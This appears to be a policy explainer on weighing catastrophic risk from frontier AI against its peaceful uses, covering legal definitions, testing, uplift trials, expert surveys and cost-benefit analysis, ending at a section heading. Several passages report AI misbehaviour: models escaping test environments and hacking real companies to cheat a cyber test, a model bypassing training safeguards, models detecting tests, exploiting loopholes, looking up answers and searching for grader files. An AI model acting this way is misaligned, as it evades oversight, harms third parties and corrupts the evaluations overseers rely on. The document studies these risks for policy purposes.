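# Weighing catastrophic risk from advanced AI in national security policy against its commercial and peaceful uses

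## What is being weighed, and why is it a national security question?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use at the time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write text, write computer code and answer scientific questions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. It lists healthcare, scientific research and education among the fields where these systems are already useful.

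The difficulty for a government is that useful and dangerous work often require the same skill. A model that can find security flaws in a huge body of code could help a hospital technician repair them or an intruder exploit them, so whether a discovery helps or hurts depends on who acts on it first. In October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

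The usual term for this is dual use. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which used it to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. People who work on arms control and export control still use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. Others use it more broadly, for anything with a good main purpose and a possible harmful one. A frontier model fits both senses, but it is an unusual case. Centrifuges for enriching uranium have so few legitimate buyers that an inspector can roughly count them, whereas a frontier model has hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom ask it for nothing that would concern an inspector.

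The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* adds that nuclear weapons began inside government, whereas private companies hold much of the expertise in AI, and that AI spreads quickly across countries and fields while most public institutions oversee a single sector. Open-weight models spread further than others because anyone can download and run them, and their makers cannot later withdraw access. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the American and Chinese militaries use Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models.

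A government can therefore rarely remove the harmful use and leave the rest alone, as it might by banning a particular weapon. If it restricts who may have a model, or what the model will answer, it also restricts the hospital technician to some extent.

### How big is a catastrophe?

In general policy discussions, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic damage. Laws need a more exact definition, and the definitions in existing laws differ greatly.

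California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and meets two further conditions. The frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing something on a short list:

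- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California doesn't count information that a model gives out if people could already get it, in substantially similar form, from somewhere other than an AI model of this general kind. This is close to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, tools and information make possible. But California's version is stricter on developers, because a company can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer.

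Legislators lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in an earlier draft to more than 50, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but kept the $1 billion threshold for damage. The wording of the law also affects which risks count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law, which covers a foreseeable and material risk, with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill. The New York test was harder to meet because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

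The US Congress defined catastrophe on a much larger scale in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act sets no numerical threshold. It uses a separate term, existential risk, for outcomes that would end in human extinction. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and the intentional or accidental dangers of emerging technologies. If an event killed one percent of humanity, about 80 million people, the death toll would be 1.6 million times the Californian threshold.

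The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. Its *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) sorts crises by who can cope with them. Local authorities can handle an emergency, and regional authorities can handle a disaster. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and at first exceeds even that, while an existential event would overwhelm every state. This scheme has the advantage of matching how governments organise themselves, but the same event might be a catastrophe in a small country and a disaster in a large one.

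The choice of definition affects which legal duties apply. If a model gave someone expert help in releasing a poison in a railway station and 60 people died, a catastrophic risk would have materialised under SB 53. The developer would have to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and a large developer should already have published how it assesses such risks. The same attack would not be of global scale under the federal Act, whose main duty is an assessment that the Department of Homeland Security coordinates and reports to Congress every ten years.

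With a low threshold, incidents may happen often enough for a government to learn from them and correct its rules, but the rules also cover more models, including many whose ordinary use does a lot of good. A high threshold covers few models, but the government has to act on tests and forecasts because there is no track record and nobody wants to wait for the first incident. SB 53 combines its low threshold with fairly mild duties, mostly to publish and report. A law with the same threshold and a power to block releases would be far more restrictive.

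Definitions also leave out some risks. Because SB 53 counts single incidents, ten thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would not meet its threshold, even though they would do $10 billion of damage in total. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up voluntary federal testing of new models, selects models by their cyber capability alone, so it would not cover a model that was brilliant at biology but mediocre at hacking.

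### Three routes to catastrophe

Planners consider deliberate misuse, loss of control, and the failure of AI inside critical or military systems.

The easiest risk to picture is deliberate misuse, such as someone with no laboratory experience using a model as a tutor to start an epidemic. Planners worry about uplift, which is how much more that person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons, which is a weaker result than finding that the models would help. Chemical weapons raise the same worry. The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks, since AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools. The Federation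 of American Scientists describes the mechanism with a formula common in security work, in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence. AI raises the threat by giving more capability to people who already had the intent.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or operator in ways they cannot readily stop, and it can happen without a malicious actor. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times. The damage was far below all of the thresholds above. The case is evidence that loss of control can happen, but it offers little evidence of how severe the harm could be.

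American agencies have since tried to define such events. Their guidance of October 16, 2026, summarised in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, describes a control incident as one in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. Unlike the computer system targeted in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the AI system is the source of the incident. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, which makes the case closer to misuse and changes the remedy.

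The remaining route is an AI error in a setting where mistakes have severe consequences, even though nobody intends harm and no system escapes human control. For example, an early-warning system might read a harmless signal as incoming missiles, and officers with only a few minutes to decide might trust it. CNAS lists accidental exchanges of weapons among its possible catastrophes, along with financial meltdowns set off by AI trading. Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person has the time and information to disagree. SB 53 mostly does not cover this route. None of its lists includes an accidental error in a power grid or radar system, and the law exempts the lawful activity of the federal government.

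In 2024 CNAS judged that AI systems of the day did not yet obviously or significantly alter existing catastrophic risks in any one field. For cyber risk, that judgement is now out of date. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that once-hypothetical risks have now been documented. They point to models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. All their examples concern cyber risk, and none involves a pathogen or a weapons system.

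People who agree on these facts can still disagree about policy because they differ on what sort of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes those who think AI is overhyped, those who think it is powerful but "normal", and those who expect superintelligence (systems far more capable than humans). Given the same evidence about AI-assisted hacking, the sceptics call the fear overrated, the "normal" camp expects better defences to spread over a couple of decades, and those who expect superintelligence may want radical new regulation soon.

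### Why security agencies, and which ones?

AI models can't always be tested the way the US road safety regulator tests cars, by driving them into a wall and publishing the results. To judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would really help someone, a tester may need to know things about weapons that governments keep secret. Intelligence on hostile states helps in judging who might exploit the answer. If a catastrophe occurs, the response may call for emergency powers that no company or consumer regulator holds.

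Handing the subject to security officials also has drawbacks. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the Associated Press quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, who argues that framing AI as a security issue brings executive discretion and secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The objection matters even to someone who cares only about catastrophe, because outsiders cannot correct a wrong judgement that is kept secret.

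Five bodies come up repeatedly. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps to protect the US government's most sensitive networks. Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The agency wants access to more than these models, according to the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

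The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, does the unclassified testing. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Under voluntary agreements with developers, it concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and it also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors. Its mission statement, on the NIST page titled with the new name, also tells it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it promotes the industry it examines. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had only $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research.

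The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power, water and hospital systems defend theirs. Its role is partly to extend the benefits of advanced AI, because Executive Order 14409 directs it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

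The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, decides which dual-use goods, software and technology need a licence to go to foreign countries or persons. It has the clearest legal power of the five bodies to stop a private company from transferring them, but that power applies only when the recipient is foreign.

Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside government that tests models before their release. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, and in October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. It also relies on Washington's goodwill. The Indian Express, in *UK given access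 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, refers to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was done. In October the British AI minister said that testing of the latest generation was under way.

### Two ways to be wrong

A policy meant to stop dangerous models can let a dangerous one through, or it can block a harmless one.

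When a dangerous model is released, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision and may live in another country, as the Australian case showed on a small scale. The developer also loses money through lawsuits and lost customers, but it cannot lose more than it owns, and an epidemic could cost far more than that. So even a sincerely cautious developer will tend to be less cautious than the public would want.

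When a government blocks a harmless model, the patients, researchers and small firms who would have used it lose its benefits, and most of them never find out. If a diagnostic tool arrives in September instead of March, nobody can identify the person who would have lived had it come sooner. The developer notices and complains, but its lost revenue is a poor measure of what the users lost. Blocking the model can also weaken security, because a rural hospital that needs a strong model to find the holes in its network is worse off without one, while an attacker may have another source.

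Approving a model that later causes a disaster can end an official's career, while delaying a good one seldom does, which pushes officials towards blocking models. Industry pressure and the fear of falling behind other countries push them towards approval, and it isn't obvious which side is stronger.

Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A government can lift a block, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This is a reason for more caution with open-weight releases, but a weaker reason to hold back other AI, because patients who go without its benefits during a delay don't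 get that time back.

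## How can a government tell which AI systems could cause a catastrophe?

A government that wants to avoid both mistakes has to identify dangerous models before they cause harm. It can analyze how a catastrophe might unfold, test models or the people who use them, ask experts, and watch for signs of harm in the real world. Each method misses something, but they don't all miss the same things.

### Breaking an attack into steps

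In threat modelling, an analyst starts with the harm and works backwards, listing everything an attacker would have to do and asking which steps an AI model would make easier. In a biological attack, someone has to choose, obtain, grow and release a pathogen. A chatbot could greatly help with the background reading but be no help in buying equipment without attracting attention.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each route to catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same knowledge serves medical research, so the hazard may never lead to the event. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat" implies an attacker, and some catastrophes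 wouldn't have one.

The analyst needs to assess the whole chain of steps in an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. The novice would complete all five about 3% of the time. A model that guaranteed success at one step would raise this to 6%. A model that raised the chance of success at every step to 75% would raise it to 24%, even though it would look less impressive in any single test.

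A threat model covers only the attacks its makers thought of. It also works less well for dangers that don't follow a series of steps officials can write down in advance. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a tightly connected system combine in ways nobody foresaw. Even a perfect threat model only tells officials what to test for, and they still have to find out what a particular AI model can do.

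### Testing the model

The simplest capability evaluation is an exam. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses that biosecurity experts worry about. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing seldom works. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, scored between 48% and 61%. Expert biologists who answered questions matched to their specialities had a median score below 31%.

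Exams like this were more useful when models knew less than biologists, because a low score was good evidence that a model couldn't substitute for one. That stopped working in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Once every model passes, the exam can't rule any of them out as dangerous, and a high score never showed that a novice could use the answers.

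Cyber tests are more realistic, because real cyberattacks also happen on computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models "capture the flag" exercises, in which they must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 linked steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The website TokenFeed reports that Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier version, and that AISI is now building harder tests.

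Other developers are not far behind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model was the second to complete one of AISI's end-to-end attack simulations. By August, OpenAI was slowing the release of a later model, Astra, because internal tests had found "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026).

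These results are strong evidence that frontier models can carry out long attacks on practice networks, but weaker evidence that they could do the same to a well-defended bank with staff watching for intruders. Capability tests also provide little evidence about the third route to catastrophe, in which a model makes an error in a radar system or power grid. A high score does not indicate this danger, and may even encourage people to rely on the model.

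### Testing people with the model

Researchers measure uplift by giving some people a model, giving others only the tools they would otherwise have, and comparing the two groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites two early attempts that found little uplift. In an OpenAI study of 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Both assessed only written answers and plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) made the comparison in a laboratory, but it was a pilot with too few participants to give a statistically significant result.

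*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

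Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. On one of those tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through almost every stage the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled these results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

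So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Still, the result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on novices. That was surprising because the experts and experienced forecasters whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish.

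The participants' behaviour helps explain the gap between exam and laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to learn from a video what healthy cells look like. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, mistakes that novices have trouble spotting. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Novices who get used to these tools or have newer models may do better.

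The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on eight sets of these tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Their average score on the pathogen exam rose from 0.10 to 0.41. The study reports an overall effect of 4.16 times, but this is an odds ratio; the ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5. So far, models seem to help novices a great deal with questions and designs but only modestly with physical work, so a government should worry most about the steps that novices can do on a computer.

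*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) used 527 teams playing attackers in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, with 67 specialists judging the results. Overall uplift stayed below the study's threshold for concern, but uplift for radiological weapons was slightly above it. Biological weapons caused the least concern, although they have received most of the attention.

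None of these trials provides much evidence about experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask sharper questions and recognise a bad answer. The METR author wants trials with teams of experts to begin now, but expects them to be substantially harder to run. Expert teams are harder to recruit, success in new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

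If AI makes novices five times as successful at laboratory work, the risk doesn't necessarily rise fivefold, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, they would associate it with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people.

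### Compared with what?

An uplift figure depends on what the comparison group has. Hong and colleagues gave their comparison group internet access but no AI. Reflection AI wanted to know the marginal risk of releasing Beam, so it compared Beam with Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model that people could already download.

In one test, twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Kimi K3 and ten using Beam. Eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. The average score was 6.6 for Kimi and 0.4 for Beam, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but ten people per model is a small sample for that conclusion. A planner who worries about the rare capable amateur would want to know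 much more about the person who scored 56.

Beam had the highest score of all 13 models on the pathogen exam, though four others scored within about a point of it. Reflection AI still rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited". It considered the exams alongside computer-based design tasks, Beam's refusals and the human trial, and judged that Beam added nothing material to what other open-weight models could already do. This reasoning has some merit, because if an attacker can download Kimi K3 today, blocking Beam would deprive its users of a useful model while barely hindering the attacker.

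But the baseline for comparison rises every time someone releases a better model. Suppose each new model improves an attacker's chances by 10% over the last. Each release looks minor, but after ten of them the attacker's chances are 2.6 times what they were, an increase nobody decided to accept.

The baseline has been moving quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. AISI put the lag behind the closed frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Some open models are further behind. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the two institutes tested jointly in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Still, a capability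 that only one company has may be free to download within months, and a decision to hold back a closed model because of its marginal risk can go out of date just as fast.

One remedy is to use two baselines. A government can compare a new model with the best model already available to see whether blocking the release would achieve anything, and with a fixed reference, such as the internet without AI, to see how far the total danger has risen. California's SB 53 uses something close to the fixed reference.

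### Asking experts

Tests and trials can only deal with dangers that someone knows how to test for. For the rest, governments rely on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent attempt to collect it. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons, and then revise. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind in which they had expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years.

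The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

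There are good reasons to discount these high estimates. One is that the threshold is fairly low. A very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert who expects expensive AI-assisted fraud may give the same figure as one who expects a plague. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a proven record in forecasting. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although those tournaments asked about a much worse event, with around 800 million deaths. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added up to get a total.

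The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. It supports putting weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities high on a security agency's list. The survey also puts environmental harm and inequality above 10% even with precautions, and no security agency tests models for those. Officials can use the survey to decide which risks to look for in a new model, but not to determine whether the model poses them.

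### Incidents and intelligence

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had left an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) calls it the first publicly known case of its kind and says the models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Meta and Anthropic soon reported incidents too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), both companies traced theirs to a contractor that had mistakenly given models internet access during tests. A Meta model instructed to attack a fictitious company broke into a real one whose website used the same name.

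The Meta model did roughly what its testers asked, but in a place they had not intended. The OpenAI models took an action nobody had asked for, which is much closer to loss of control. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* judges that the damage was limited but that the same capabilities could enable worse attacks.

Incidents are useful evidence because nobody has to argue about whether the test was realistic, but they only help if someone notices them. OpenAI's staff did not realise that its models had broken out a second time until the software platform Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. If the developer can miss such an event, a government's count of reports includes only the incidents that were noticed. The government also can't work out how often incidents happen, since only the companies know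 how many test runs passed without trouble. For the most serious dangers, a government may get no warning from earlier incidents, because the first clear one might be the catastrophe.

Intelligence agencies can look for dangerous AI systems that no company will report. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), argues that checking the safety of commercial products is only part of the job. The historian Philip Zelikow said in a Hoover Institution interview that a hostile state might build models for purposes no company has, with data no company uses. Testing American chatbots would not reveal those models. Intelligence can also provide evidence of intent, which capability tests do not measure.

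Outsiders, though, have to take its conclusions largely on trust. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would transform offensive hacking within months, as The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* reports. A company reading that warning can't see the evidence behind it. Zelikow himself says early predictions about game-changing technologies are usually wrong.

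### Putting AI on the national list

Many governments list the main dangers they face in a risk register. Britain's National Risk Register plots dangers such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks by likelihood and by the impact of a reasonable worst case, so that ministers can see whether they are spending too much on one and too little on another. Its 2023 edition treated AI mostly as a "chronic" risk, a long-running problem that can't be plotted as a single event.

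The nearest American equivalent for the largest disasters is the assessment that Congress required in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, did the research and published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. The assessment covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war and rapid climate change.

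Listing AI in a national risk register alongside dangers such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and pandemics is useful, because a security budget has to cover all of them. But while astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date eruptions, there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. AI also makes some of the other risks worse, particularly pandemics, so officials who give it a separate entry can count the same deaths twice or miss them altogether. And a register that they revise every year or two can't keep up with models that appear every few weeks. A government can use the register to decide how much to spend on looking for dangerous models, but not to identify them.

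### What a failed test is worth

Suppose an agency reviews 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the flagged models are harmless. If the agency blocked everything it flagged, it would mostly be blocking useful products, even though its test is 90% accurate for both dangerous and harmless models.

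This happens because the test has many more harmless models to misjudge than dangerous ones. If only one of the hundred models were dangerous, the same test would flag about 11, and more than 90% of those would be harmless.

The agency then gives the 14 flagged models a second test, which also catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
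|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| First test, then second test | 4.05 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

The second test nearly eliminates the false alarms. It also almost doubles the number of dangerous models that get through, from an average of half a model to about one, because a dangerous model has two chances to pass. Whether the second test is worth using depends on how much harm a missed model would do, so the agency needs a way to value that harm. An agency that fears misses can loosen the first test so that it flags more models, and use the second to clear the harmless ones.

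Testing in two stages also saves money. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. At that price, a separate trial for each of the 14 flagged models would cost about $27 million, compared with $190 million for all 100. The actual saving would be smaller, because most of the cost is fixed and one trial can cover several models. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for only five trials.

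The example assumes that we know what share of dangerous models each test catches. A doctor can measure this for a new medical test by trying it on patients who are known to be ill. Nobody has a collection of AI models that are known to be capable of causing a catastrophe, so nobody knows whether a given test catches 90% of them or 40%. The example also assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If both rely on exam questions, both will wrongly flag a harmless model that has broad knowledge.

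### When the test itself misleads

A more troublesome shared mistake occurs when a model detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often, and exploit loopholes more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model that behaves differently under test could pass both screens for the same reason, and it might well be the most capable model in the batch.

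Scores can also be too high. CAISI read transcripts of 40 standard hacking exercises and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution on the internet. In Reflection AI's biology tests, Beam searched its test computer for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but an agency that looked only at the final score would not know it had tried, and reading the transcripts takes far longer.

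Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training their models on the answers, and there are obvious further reasons to keep questions about weapons secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this objection to the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, since the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which have security clearance and take no money from the developers concerned, should check the work, which would keep the questions secret.

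Most of the people who know enough to design a good test work for the companies whose models need testing. They know their own models' weak points, have the computing power, and can test months before release, but they also have a commercial interest in the result.

### Should the government do its own testing?

Zelikow and his co-authors think a government has to be at the front of AI research itself. In the Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow compares AI with the discovery of nuclear fission. Governments did not try to ban fission research, so they had to be at the front of it to know what an enemy might do. He thinks a ban on AI research would probably be futile too. With AI, though, private companies have most of the skill, so the government needs a partnership with them on a scale it has seldom attempted. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the essay, open-weight models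 are a special case, and governments need, at a minimum, their own independent means of evaluating them before deployment.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for innovation. It argues that companies lack both the national security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage these risks, and that a government that fails to anticipate them will tend to overreact when something goes wrong. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades. The paper recommends funding CAISI properly and having it lead on AI risk across the government, protecting whistleblowers by law, and planning for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Voluntary arrangements have since expanded. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft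 and xAI before their release.

This is a good reason for an agency to be competent at testing, and harmless models benefit most from that competence. An agency with only a crude test must either block many harmless models or let every model through. An agency that can also run the second test faces a less stark choice.

The main objection is that officials may measure what is easy to measure. A computer can mark a hacking exercise in seconds, while a laboratory trial with human beginners takes months and one with experts would take longer. Nobody has a standard test for whether a country is slowly handing too many decisions to machines. An agency under pressure to produce results will naturally run more of the quick, automated tests. Executive Order 14409 already shows signs of this, since it selects models by cyber capability alone. Once a company's right to sell a model depends on a test,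 developers will also learn to pass that test, and a dangerous model with an unusual profile could be certified.

The objection applies more to relying on one quick test than to government testing itself, because a company in a hurry faces the same temptation. It would help to adopt the METR author's proposal to keep the quick exams for each release and run thorough human trials about twice a year to check whether the exams are still informative. Four new frontier models appeared during the eight-week biology trial, so a separate trial for each model isn't feasible. The author adds that an open-weight model needs the thorough test before release, because results that arrive afterward would be too late. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than anyone thought, its developer can still tighten the safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable.

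## How can an unlikely catastrophe be compared with large everyday benefits?

Suppose testers find a dangerous capability in a new AI model that hospitals, laboratories and software firms are waiting to use. Someone in government has to decide how much safety to buy, and at what cost to those users. The standard method is cost-benefit analysis, in which officials express both sides in money. A protective measure passes if:

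*fall in the probability of the catastrophe × loss if it happens > benefits forgone*

### A delay of 30 days

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would be worth $60 billion a year more to civilian users than the best model they already have. The government holds it back for 30 days while experts try to make it safer, which costs the users about $4.9 billion. The danger is a disaster that would kill a million people. If officials value each death avoided at $13 million, the disaster would be a loss of $13 trillion, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of the disaster by at least about 0.04 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 2,600.

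The same delay would not be worthwhile to prevent a disaster that kills 50 people. Those deaths are valued at $650 million, and users would lose more than seven times that amount even if the delay were certain to prevent them. California's legal threshold for a catastrophe is close to that level, but its law doesn't delay the release of models.

The result depends heavily on what the $60 billion measures. If it were the model's total value, and an older model already supplied nine tenths of it, the delay would cost only $490 million and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 1 in 26,000. Users' losses, like the risk, are measured by the difference the delay makes. But if the new model would help doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a month, waiting would cost another $13 billion, and the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.14 percentage points.

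The delay also has to remove danger, not just postpone it. If the experts change nothing in those 30 days, the model is as dangerous when released as it would have been without the delay, and users have lost $4.9 billion in benefits to postpone the danger by a month.

### The price of a life

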